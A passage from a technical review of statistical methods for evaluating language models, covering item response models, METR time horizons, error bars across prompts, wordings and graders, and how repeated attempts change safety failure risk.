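With a dozen models and thousands of items, each item's parameters are estimated from only a dozen answers. Estimating them jointly with the abilities brings back the incidental-parameter bias, and averaging over a distribution of difficulties requires assuming its shape. Evaluators have found several ways to add information about the items.

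The most direct approach is to calibrate the items on many earlier models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this in *tinyBenchmarks*, an early application to language models, using results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face. They fitted a two-parameter item response model with several abilities to the results of three quarters of these models. For MMLU, they then sorted questions with similar parameters into 100 groups and kept one question from each. To score a new model, they held the item parameters fixed and estimated only its abilities, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

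With these 100 questions, they predicted a new model's accuracy on all 14,000 to within about 2 points on average. For a model with an accuracy of 70%, a random sample would need more than 300 questions to do as well. The error stayed within 4 points for almost every model. Accuracy was only slightly harder to predict for forty models that specialised in fields such as code or biology. But Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause larger errors, and they recommend periodically recalibrating the items on newer models.

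New questions have no earlier results, so Truong and colleagues predict their difficulty from the text. They turn each question into an embedding of 4,096 numbers and fit one linear formula from embeddings to difficulties. The number of unknowns therefore doesn't grow with the number of questions. Across the 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question.

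Text can't capture everything that makes an item hard, and the resulting errors in predicted difficulty bias the ability estimates. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, estimated gaps between models are about 14% too small, because unexplained differences between items make the success rate rise less steeply with ability. Adding items doesn't remove this bias, but it shrinks all the gaps by a similar factor, so it affects predicted success rates more than rankings.

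Taking several samples per item is another way to learn more from few models, since a pass rate is more informative than a single answer. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, model continuous scores between 0 and 1 by assuming that

log-odds of the score = a_i × θ_m − b_i + normal noise

This formula was designed for measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a translation or summary with a reference text. It suits pass rates only when k, the number of samples per item, is large. A pass rate of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The formula also assumes one noise level per item, but the noise in the log-odds depends on the pass rate. With five samples, its variance is roughly 0.8 at a rate of 0.5 and 2.2 at a rate of 0.9.

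A binomial model of the number of passes avoids both problems. If the two-parameter formula gives the right pass rate for every model and item, k independent samples on an item carry k times the information of one. But if the true rates scatter around the formula, as the overdispersed results in agent tests suggest, repeated samples on one item add less information than new items would.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

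METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, replaces the difficulty parameter with a measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task and then fits a logistic curve for each agent. With t_i as the human time for task i, the curve is

log-odds that agent m succeeds = β_m × log(h_m/t_i)

The agent's 50% time horizon, h_m, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the terms of the two-parameter model, log h_m is the ability and log t_i, where t_i is the length of task i, is the difficulty, but the slope varies by agent instead of by item. The only unknowns are each agent's horizon and slope, so adding tasks creates no incidental parameters.

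The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives it as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent's 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and half an hour when β is 0.5.

METR fits each agent separately, so a new agent's results can't change the horizons of older ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task. METR computes confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts. Until March 2026, its fit mistakenly included a penalty term, so the published horizons were not the maximum-likelihood estimates.

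METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

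This method only works if the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. When METR applied it to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it left out those where the link was too weak. It required that doubling the human time multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28 for at least half of the models.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how task difficulty varies with log human time, using the kind of data METR uses, with 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Fithian let the data determine the curve rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out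 results better than the straight line did.

The human times are uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the times would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate.

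METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also offers a rough check on whether the estimated ability depends on the items. It recomputed many horizons with more tasks and new software for running them, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. This is encouraging, although a horizon could change a lot and still fall within a wide interval.

### Neural networks, faster fits and shared abilities

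Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an even larger model to results for only 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Besides difficulty and discrimination, each item has a floor c for lucky guesses and a ceiling d for flawed questions that even the best models sometimes fail:

pass rate = c + (d − c) × two-parameter pass rate

PSN-IRT uses one neural network to estimate the abilities and another to estimate the item parameters. It was trained on 60% of the answers, which leaves about seven answers per item to estimate each item's four parameters.

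PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out answers correctly, while four standard ways of fitting the same four-parameter formula predicted between 70.7% and 72.1%. Deep-IRT, an earlier neural method built on the one-parameter model, reached 79.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the neural networks rather than the extra item parameters. The comparison lacks a standard Rasch fit, which would have been a stronger baseline with so few answers per item.

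Zhou, Huang and colleagues also split the test answers in two and ranked the models on each half. The two PSN-IRT rankings agreed perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 1.0000, compared with 0.9697 for most of the other methods. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers the correlation by 2/66, so a correlation of 0.9697 means the two rankings ordered one pair differently.

Their results on choosing items are similarly fragile. They picked the 1,000 most informative items and compared the resulting rankings with human preferences. Among the stronger models, the correlation was 0.90 with the selected items and 0.24 with all the items. These correspond to one and eight reversed pairs out of 21, so only seven models were compared. With the weaker models included, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.64, or seven and eight reversed pairs out of 45. They estimated the items' parameters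 from the same models they then ranked, so ranking new models would be a fairer test.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, sought a faster way to fit all abilities and item parameters of a two-parameter model jointly. The logistic loss (the negative log-likelihood) has curvature p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4, so a parabola with curvature 1/4 can bound the loss from above and touch it at the current estimates. Each step finds estimates that lower the parabola's value, which is an easy least-squares problem and can never raise the true loss. Statisticians call this majorization-minimization.

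The method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative on 2,211 models and six benchmarks with 541 to 12,032 items. The alternatives were two general-purpose optimisers and mirt, a standard package that maximises the marginal likelihood. The mirt package failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. Qu and colleagues left a fourth alternative, py-irt, out of the comparison on real data because it was so inaccurate on simulated data.

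With 2,211 answers per item, joint estimation should have negligible bias. The algorithm's convergence proof doesn't guarantee the same for small tables, because it shows only that the calculation reaches a solution, which could still be biased. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no error bounds for the estimates.

They found that ranking models by ability differed more from ranking them by average accuracy on benchmarks whose items varied more in discrimination. They suggest that plain accuracy may underrate some models, such as Qwen2.5-72B on the MATH benchmark. But with one ability and positive discriminations, the two rankings should converge as items are added. If the rankings still differ after thousands of items, either the models are very close in ability or the items measure more than one ability.

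LEGO-IRT, the method of Liao and colleagues, allows for this by adding a benchmark-specific part to each model's general ability. They tested 70 models on 8,918 items from five benchmarks. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, LEGO-IRT predicted held-out answers better than a standard item response model, the tinyBenchmarks method and each item's average score.

Liao and colleagues also scored five models as if they were new, using random sets of 100 summarisation or translation items, and measured how far each model's rank moved from its rank in a joint fit of all 70 models. With LEGO-IRT, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summarisation rank was off by 1.2 places on average, compared with 8.4 with plain means. LEGO-IRT did better than plain means in eight of the ten comparisons, but worse for the weakest of the five models on both tasks.

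They also compared the general ability with human votes on 40 models. Its rank correlation with the votes was 0.836, against 0.812 for the average score on the best single benchmark. The difference is small for 40 models, and the general ability had the advantage of using three benchmarks, so an average over all three would have been the natural comparison.

### Is one ability enough?

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested several theories of what a leaderboard measures, using the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each theory implies a pattern of correlations between items. The table shows how far the observed correlations departed from that pattern (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well each theory predicted held-out answers.

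| Theory | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that drives the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

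Hardy and colleagues prefer a theory with a general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities, and reject theories with only a single ability or only unrelated ones. Their preferred theory fits the correlations nearly as well as the most flexible theory and predicts answers much better. The general ability was strong and rose steadily with model size.

A single ability is still a fair approximation for many purposes. It predicts answers fairly well in this study. In the data of Truong and colleagues, giving each model a separate ability for every dataset raised the AUC on held-out answers only from 0.83 to 0.87. Benchmark labels may also be the wrong way to group items. The flexible theories still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, so part of these theories' advantage comes from flexibility alone.

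None of the six theories explained all the correlations. Some pairs of items remained related after accounting for the abilities, which violates the assumption of local independence. The usual standard error of an ability estimate depends on this assumption, because the information from separate items adds up only if the answers are independent given the ability.

Suppose a Rasch test has 1,000 items that a model passes half the time. The total information is 250, so the standard error is 0.063. If the items come in groups of ten with a leftover correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the standard error is 0.087. A leftover correlation of only 0.01 has a larger effect if it holds between every pair of items, raising the standard error to 0.21. With 10,000 such items, the usual formula gives 0.02, but the true standard error is still 0.20 because all the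 items share a second influence, which adding more of them can't average out.

Related models cause a similar problem for the item parameters. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence about an item than 4,000 independent models would. The parameter estimates then look more precise than they are, and they mostly reflect the model families with the most entries.

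These choices matter most at the top of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by general ability, after modelling the effects of size, training method and contributor. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The choice of the best model therefore depends heavily on which ability the evaluator wants to measure. The original leaders were not necessarily misplaced, because the leaderboard average also reflects benchmark-specific skills.

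### An ability is not a failure rate

The main objection to using a latent ability in safety evaluations is that it has meaning only relative to the items and models used to define it. The zero of the scale is often the average of the models in the calibration set, so recalibrating with safer models would give the same answers a lower score. METR's time horizons are measured in human time, so they do not depend on other models in this way, but they still depend on the choice of tasks and people.

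Truong and colleagues estimated the safety of four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and got abilities of 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June, 0.02 for November and −0.63 for version 0125. (They date the last one to January 2023, but OpenAI released it in January 2024, so safety on this benchmark fell twice in a row.) If the Rasch model holds, the June version's odds of responding safely were 2.6 times the November version's on every prompt. The June version would fail 27% of the time on a prompt that the November version fails half the time, and 0.4% of the time on a prompt that the November version fails 1% of the time. We can't tell from the abilities alone which of these prompts is closer to actual use.

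Defenders of latent abilities can reply that failure rates are easy to compute once the item parameters are known. Maia Polo and colleagues do this for accuracy by adding the observed scores on the items they asked to the predicted pass rates on the rest:

predicted average = (Σ observed scores + Σ predicted rates)/number of items

The same formula works for failures. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 of 1,000 prompts and sees four failures, and the fitted model predicts a 3% failure rate on the other 900, or 27 failures. The estimated failure rate for the full set is (4 + 27)/1,000, or 3.1%. An evaluator could also weight the prompts to match the mix expected in deployment, which an ability score alone doesn't allow.

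Since a Rasch fit to a full table only reproduces the observed average, the method helps when some prompts are missing. Its accuracy then depends on the model of item responses. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that a wrong model causes a bias that does not vanish as more items are observed. They therefore combine the prediction with the plain average of the observed scores. For a random sample of n items, the plain average gets the weight

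λ = b²/(v/n + b²)

where b is the typical error of the prediction and v is the variance of a single score. In the 1,000-prompt example, v is 0.0384. If b is 2 percentage points, the plain average gets about half the weight with 100 prompts and 91% with 1,000.

An error of 2 percentage points is small for an accuracy of 70%, but it could make a failure rate of 1% look like 0% or 3%. Estimates of low failure rates are also sensitive to the assumed curve. On a prompt whose difficulty is 6 units below the model's ability, the Rasch model predicts a failure rate of 0.25%. If the model also fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the true rate is about 1.2%, five times the predicted rate.

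Maia Polo and colleagues expect their estimates to be least accurate for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. A generally safe model that fails on one unusual attack has the same pattern. That failure counts as chance in the fitted curve, which then predicts safe behaviour on similar prompts that the evaluator skipped.

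## Which variation the error bar should cover

An error bar describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the evaluation, so its width depends on what they would change in the repeat. In the 1,000-prompt example with four samples per prompt, the standard error of the mean failure rate is 0.25 percentage points if the repeat uses the same prompts and 0.43 if it uses 1,000 new ones. A repeat could also change the wording of the instructions, the temperature or the grader. Evaluators who agree on how to combine the scores can still disagree about which of these changes to count.

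### The same prompts or new ones

If the prompts stay the same, only the within-prompt part of the variance counts, which makes the standard error smaller:

| Samples per prompt | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 points | 0.62 points |
| 4 | 0.25 points | 0.43 points |
| 100 | 0.05 points | 0.36 points |

The last column is the ordinary standard error of the average. As NIST points out, it is valid for the wider population of prompts but gives intervals that are too wide for the prompts in the test. With four samples per prompt in the example, they are 1.7 times too wide.

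The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for a benchmark's prompts but not for the population those prompts were drawn from. Suppose a second model has the same variances as the one in the example, and the two models' true rates correlate at 0.5 across prompts. With four samples per prompt, a gap of 0.8 points between their scores would be 2.2 standard errors for these 1,000 prompts but only 1.6 for the population.

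The choice of which variation to cover matters more for some tasks than for others. NIST's report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), splits the variance of benchmark results into between-question and within-question parts. In one example from NIST's summary, models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, answering questions about small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Accuracy varied more between questions on the table task, while answers to the same question varied more on the argument task. With the same number of questions and one answer to each, the ordinary error bars would be about the same, but holding the questions fixed would shrink the error bar more for the table task.

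### Is there a population to sample from?

The main objection to the wider error bar is that nobody drew the prompts of a typical benchmark at random from a list of all possible prompts, because no such list exists. In some uses, only the prompts in the test matter. For example, a developer who reruns the same safety tests before every release wants to know whether the new model does worse on those tests, so the luck involved in choosing them is irrelevant.

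The argument for the wider error bar is that most readers of a score care about prompts beyond the ones tested. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment from psychology that Coleman proposed in 1964. One experimenter picks some nouns and some verbs and finds that people do better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant even if people do equally well on nouns and verbs in general, because recruiting more participants doesn't make up for testing only a few words. In 1973 Clark called the mistake of generalizing from such results to all words the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Similarly, drawing more samples on the same prompts doesn't make up for testing only a few prompts.

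One answer to the missing list is to define the population by how the benchmark was made. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, suggest treating the questions as independent draws from a distribution that the benchmark's author implicitly created. This gives the calculation a meaning, but the 0.43 points then cover only the variation expected from another 1,000 prompts written by the same authors using the same methods, and a user's prompts may be quite different. Messing accepts this limit in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, noting that a toxicity test without any coded hate speech can give a precise estimate for an incomplete domain.

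For anyone interested in other prompts, the wider error bar is therefore best read as a minimum. The objection doesn't justify using the narrower one, which leaves out even more variation.

Sometimes a list of all the relevant prompts exists, such as a company's log of user requests. If the 1,000 prompts are a random sample from a log of 5,000, and the target is the mean for the whole log, the between-prompt part of the variance shrinks by a fifth and the standard error is 0.41 points. If the test covers the whole log, the between-prompt part is zero.

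### One wording among many

Even with a random sample of tasks, an evaluator usually asks about all of them in the same way. Ball and colleagues showed how much this can matter by asking GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of two different words. They generated 500 new lists for each version of the task. For lists of 20 words, accuracy was as follows:

| Version of the task | Correct answers |
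|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% |
| Question placed after the list instead of before it | 76.2% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach" | 29.6% |
| Counted word makes up about 70% of the list instead of 50% | 30.8% |

The usual 95% margin on the first figure is 4.4 points. It covers the choice of lists, because each trial used a new list, but not the choice of wording, because every trial used the same wording. No simple correction would fix this, because the same change can raise or lower accuracy. Making the counted word more common lowered accuracy on lists of 10 from 89.0% to 70.2%, but raised it on lists of 30 from 12.4% to 19.0%. GPT-4 is an old model, and its trouble with counting is weak evidence about current models, but the error bar would omit the effect of wording for any model that is sensitive to it.

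Jo and Wilson build this sensitivity into a model of the scores:

score on question i = θ_i + s(x_i) + noise

Here θ_i is the model's accuracy on question i averaged over all natural ways of phrasing it, and s(x_i) is the effect of the phrasing x_i that the benchmark uses. With one phrasing per question, the two can't be separated, because raising θ_i by 5 points and lowering s(x_i) by 5 points would produce the same scores. The phrasing effects would cancel out over many questions if they were independent, but Jo and Wilson argue that they are not, because a benchmark's author phrases the questions in related ways.

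For seven small open models on eight tasks, the original benchmark scores differed systematically from averages over reworded versions in 38 of 56 comparisons, by up to 15 points. The direction varied: on a rhyming task, the original wording made one model look worse and two others look better. Larger models were less sensitive, but GPT-4.1 mini's original score on a film-recommendation task still differed from its average over reworded versions by about 8 points.

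Jo and Wilson recommend averaging over the rewordings of each question and then resampling whole questions to get the error bar. They also adapt the two-parameter model to choose informative questions, which gave comparable standard errors with 4% to 27% of the questions. Both methods need a source of rewordings. Jo and Wilson call the full space of phrasings "unknowable in practice" and suggest generating rewordings with grammatical rules or a capable language model. The estimate is then an average over the phrasings that the generator tends to produce. Checking whether these phrasings are closer to actual use than the original wording would require comparing them with users' own.

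Running every question under many wordings takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that reduces the compute by trying each question under only a few of the available templates. It then predicts the missing results by fitting a Rasch-type model in which templates take the place of AI models. On MMLU, PromptEval could estimate how accuracy varied over 100 templates with the compute of two to four ordinary runs.

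The study also measured how much the prompt's wording affects MMLU scores for 15 open models. Within one subject, the best and worst of the 100 templates were typically about 10 points apart. The extremes of 100 draws from a normal distribution are about five standard deviations apart, so using one arbitrary template adds an error of roughly 2 points to a subject score. Over all 57 subjects, the differences were much smaller, and the same model came first under every template. We would expect this if a template helps on some subjects and hurts on others. If its effects were independent across subjects, the error on the overall score would be only about 0.3 points.

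### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, handles several sources of variation at once. It gives each source its own variance, called a variance component, and works out how a given design would reduce it. With n prompts, V wordings of the instructions and k samples for each combination,

variance of the average = prompts/n + wordings/V + (prompts × wordings)/(n × V) + noise/(n × V × k)

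The second term is the variance of a wording's overall effect, which shifts every prompt's average score. The third is an interaction, which arises when a wording makes some prompts harder and others easier. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the second, so an evaluation with one wording has an error that more prompts or samples can't reduce.

Suppose that changing the wording shifts the failure rate in the 1,000-prompt example with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that there is no interaction. With four answers per prompt, the standard errors would be:

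| What a repeat would change | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's randomness | 0.25 points | 0.03 points |
| Also the prompts | 0.43 points | 0.04 points |
| Also the wording, with one wording for all four answers | 1.09 points | 1.00 points |
| Also the wording, with a different wording for each answer | 0.66 points | 0.50 points |

The last two designs cost the same to run. Using several wordings also makes it harder for a developer to exploit the noise by picking a favorable wording. A developer who tried ten wordings and reported only the best would, on average, show a failure rate of about 2.5% instead of 4%.

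An error bar that leaves out variation from wording becomes less reliable as the test grows, because the bar narrows while the error from wording remains. In a simulation by Messing, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 prompts and 5% with 2,000. The 5% isn't an estimate for any real benchmark, because Messing set the effects of wording, temperature and grader to similar sizes to make each one visible.

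Messing treats prompts and wordings as random draws, because the test could have used others of the same kind, but treats temperature and the grading model as fixed choices. Evaluators choose a temperature rather than sampling it from a population, and its effects are not linear, so results at 0.7 don't predict results at 1.2. For fixed choices, Messing recommends reporting how the score changes between settings.

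Graders can be treated as a sample of all capable graders or as the only graders the claim is about. Kishore (2026) illustrates the difference with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models to rate texts. Three models rate 120 emails by language learners, using four wordings of the same scoring guide and five runs each. Kishore measures reliability as the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the emails. For four wordings and three models with one run each, reliability is 0.93 if the three models stand for all capable graders and 0.98 if the claim is only about these three.

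Kishore also shows why agreement between repeated runs is a poor check of reliability. Five runs of one model with one wording had agreement coefficients between 0.91 and 0.94. But when wording and model counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore wants to tell the emails apart, so differences between them are the signal, but differences between prompts are a source of error when estimating a mean failure rate for new prompts.

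### Using a pilot to set the design

An evaluator first estimates the variance components in a pilot that tries every prompt with every wording and grader, then uses the formula to predict the error of other designs. According to Messing, 30 prompts with two wordings and three repeats (180 calls, for less than a dollar) are enough to show which source is largest. A larger pilot of 4,050 calls cost $16 and ranked the main sources in the same order as a full study of 54,000 calls. Its prediction of the full study's variance was within 5.8% for pairwise judgements but 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. The pilot was a subset of the full study's data, so a separate pilot might be less accurate.

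Variance estimates based on few wordings or graders can be almost useless. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance due to some models being harsher graders than others was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 because there were only three models. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten.

Messing ran full studies on several tasks. In the safety study, three grading models judged 141 answers to hazardous prompts, using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. The interaction between answers and graders was the largest component, accounting for 44% of the variance. The graders had similar overall rates, and their disagreement was mostly about which answers were safe. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The formula predicted that using three graders and three wordings without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared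 with one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions. The design based on the variance components, which added wordings once it had used all the questions, had roughly half the error of ordinary single-wording designs with the same number of calls. Its intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the single-wording designs.

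Adding questions doesn't reduce the effect of wording on a model's MMLU score, so wording's share of the variance of a single answer is misleading. Messing calls the effect negligible because that share is only 0.5%. The total variance was 0.144, so wording contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points to the overall score. With one answer to each of 200 questions, everything else combined also contributes about 2.7 points. On the full benchmark of 14,000 questions, everything else would contribute only 0.3 points, while wording would still contribute 2.7. The estimate for wording is rough, because it comes from five wordings and two of the three models were hardly affected by them. The PromptEval results suggest a smaller effect for most models.

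### Does averaging over designs give better answers?

A wider error bar better reflects disagreement between designs, but it doesn't show that their average is closer to the truth than a single design. Messing tested this on 50 model responses about state institutions. Nine people had judged which country each response favoured, and Messing compared their majority verdicts with those of 45 automated pipelines, each with a different combination of wording, grader and temperature. Single pipelines agreed with the majority verdicts 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over graders and temperatures gave 80% agreement, higher than 73% of the single pipelines achieved.

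The gain over the average pipeline is about two responses out of 50, and roughly a quarter of the single pipelines did at least as well, but an evaluator without human labels can't tell which ones those are. Disagreement between pipelines was a more useful signal. The automated verdicts matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where the pipelines agreed most, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they agreed least. An evaluator could send the responses with the least agreement to human reviewers.

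Messing also checked how often 95% intervals from single pipelines contained the average over designs:

| Task | Ordinary interval | Interval with all sources |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 93% | 93% |
| Safety of answers | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning, rated from 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

For the last two tasks, the target was the average over all three graders. An ordinary interval from one grader misses this target partly because that grader's own average is different. As an estimate of how the same grader would score more answers, the ordinary interval is more accurate than the table suggests. On MMLU, where an answer key determines which answers are correct, the two kinds of interval did equally well.

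### Graders that disagree

Safety tests rarely have an answer key, so the choice of grader can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split five safety benchmarks based on AI providers' usage policies into their prompts and their scorers (the grading model with its instructions and threshold). They tested 13 open models with every combination of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that answer, so differences between scorers could not come from randomness in the models' answers.

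Swapping the scorer moved the estimated share of unsafe answers by a median standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 9.9 points for swapping the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The difference between scorers is clearer in the extreme case, where one scorer marked 97.4% of answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe and the other four marked between about 12% and 45%.

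Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "unsafe". One scorer flags anything that raises an ethical concern, another requires specific harmful details, and the scorer with the 97.4% rate counts nearly any answer as unsafe. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under most combinations, but one finance model in the middle moved by up to nine places. Rankings also agreed much more closely across benchmarks for fraud than for privacy, where the boundary between explaining and helping is less clear.

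Small changes to one grader's instructions can also change how models rank. In the PromptEval study, Maia Polo and colleagues gave a grading model 100 versions of its instructions, and 36% of the versions changed the ranking of four similar models. More capable graders don't necessarily agree more. When Messing regraded 24 safety items with three frontier models, disagreement about particular items made up 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% for a more mixed group of graders.

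More samples can't correct a grader that makes systematic errors. Let f be the share of acceptable answers that it marks as failures, and m the share of real failures that it misses. The average score then converges to

true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

This expression does not depend on n or k. With a true failure rate of 4%, f = 2% and m = 10%, it gives 5.5%. False alarms affect this result more than misses do because 96% of the answers are acceptable.

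If people label some of the answers, the evaluator can estimate f and m and solve for the true rate:

true rate = (average score − f)/(1 − f − m)

The labels then become the main source of uncertainty. With 200 acceptable answers labelled, the uncertainty in f alone adds a standard error of 1.1 points to the corrected rate, more than twice the 0.43 points from prompts and samples. Reducing that error to 0.43 points would take over 1,200 labelled answers. The labellers must also agree on what counts as a failure.

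Adding graders reduces the error only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. In a simulation, Kishore gave the grading models a shared preference for longer emails. The combined ratings were highly reliable and correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, so the usual checks did not reveal this bias. It appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between the models' ratings and the human ratings grew with email length.

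An average over graders can also be meaningless. In a test of which of two responses was more conservative, one of Messing's three graders chose the first response 5% to 15% of the time, another 22% to 34%, and the third 55% to 71%, depending on the settings. Messing left this test out of the comparison of intervals because the 34% average combined three incompatible answers.

### Evidence for a particular use

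The right error bar depends on what will differ between the test and actual use, which evaluators can often check. If a product always sends the same instructions at the same temperature, the test should use those settings, and the error bar doesn't need to cover other wordings. If users write their own instructions, a pilot test with a sample of them would show how much the wording affects scores.

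A second test set can show whether the wider error bar is wide enough to cover variation in the prompts. Suppose two teams each write 1,000 prompts from the same specification and collect four answers to each. If both sets come from the same population as the example, their average failure rates should differ by less than 1.2 points about 95% of the time. A much larger gap would mean that the teams had different kinds of prompts in mind, and that 0.43 points understates the uncertainty about a third set. To check the grader, the evaluator needs human labels on a random sample of answers from each model, because a grader may make different mistakes on different models.

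A record of past predictions would be the most direct evidence. A developer could compare the 95% interval published for each earlier model with the failure rate later observed in use, using the same definition of failure. If far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the observed rate, the intervals left out some variation that matters for that use.

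## Average rate or rare failures

A safety estimate can describe the typical answer or the worst that many attempts will produce. The average failure rate predicts the total number of failures. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time will fail about 10,000 times in a million answers. The average is the right figure if each failure does a little harm and the harm adds up. It is less useful if a single failure is enough to cause serious harm, for example when someone repeats a dangerous request until the model complies. The evaluator then needs the chance of at least one failure in many attempts, which depends on the whole distribution of per-prompt failure rates.

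### Equal averages, different risks

If a prompt has failure rate p and the attempts are independent, at least one of m attempts fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B's rates follow a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which also has a mean of 1%. The table shows the share of prompts that fail at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
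|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

B is safer against someone who keeps retrying a randomly chosen prompt, because about two thirds of its prompts fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. But about 2% of B's prompts fail more than 10% of the time, and someone who knew those prompts would need only a few attempts.

The distribution matters only when people repeat prompts. If N people each send one randomly drawn prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − mean rate)^N, which is the same for both models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for a stream of unrelated harmful requests.

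Rankings can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often within 15 attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found a similar reversal on 1,060 competition mathematics problems. A small model trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than its base model when each had up to 10 attempts, but fewer when each had 61 or more. Yang attributes such losses to the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model occasionally solved and the trained model never did.

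Estimates for many attempts are very sensitive to grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers barely changes an average failure rate of 4%, but over 1,000 attempts it would flag at least one answer on 63% of prompts where every answer was acceptable. Feng and colleagues used two graders on the same attack and model, and the share of requests that succeeded within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one and 88.0% with the other.

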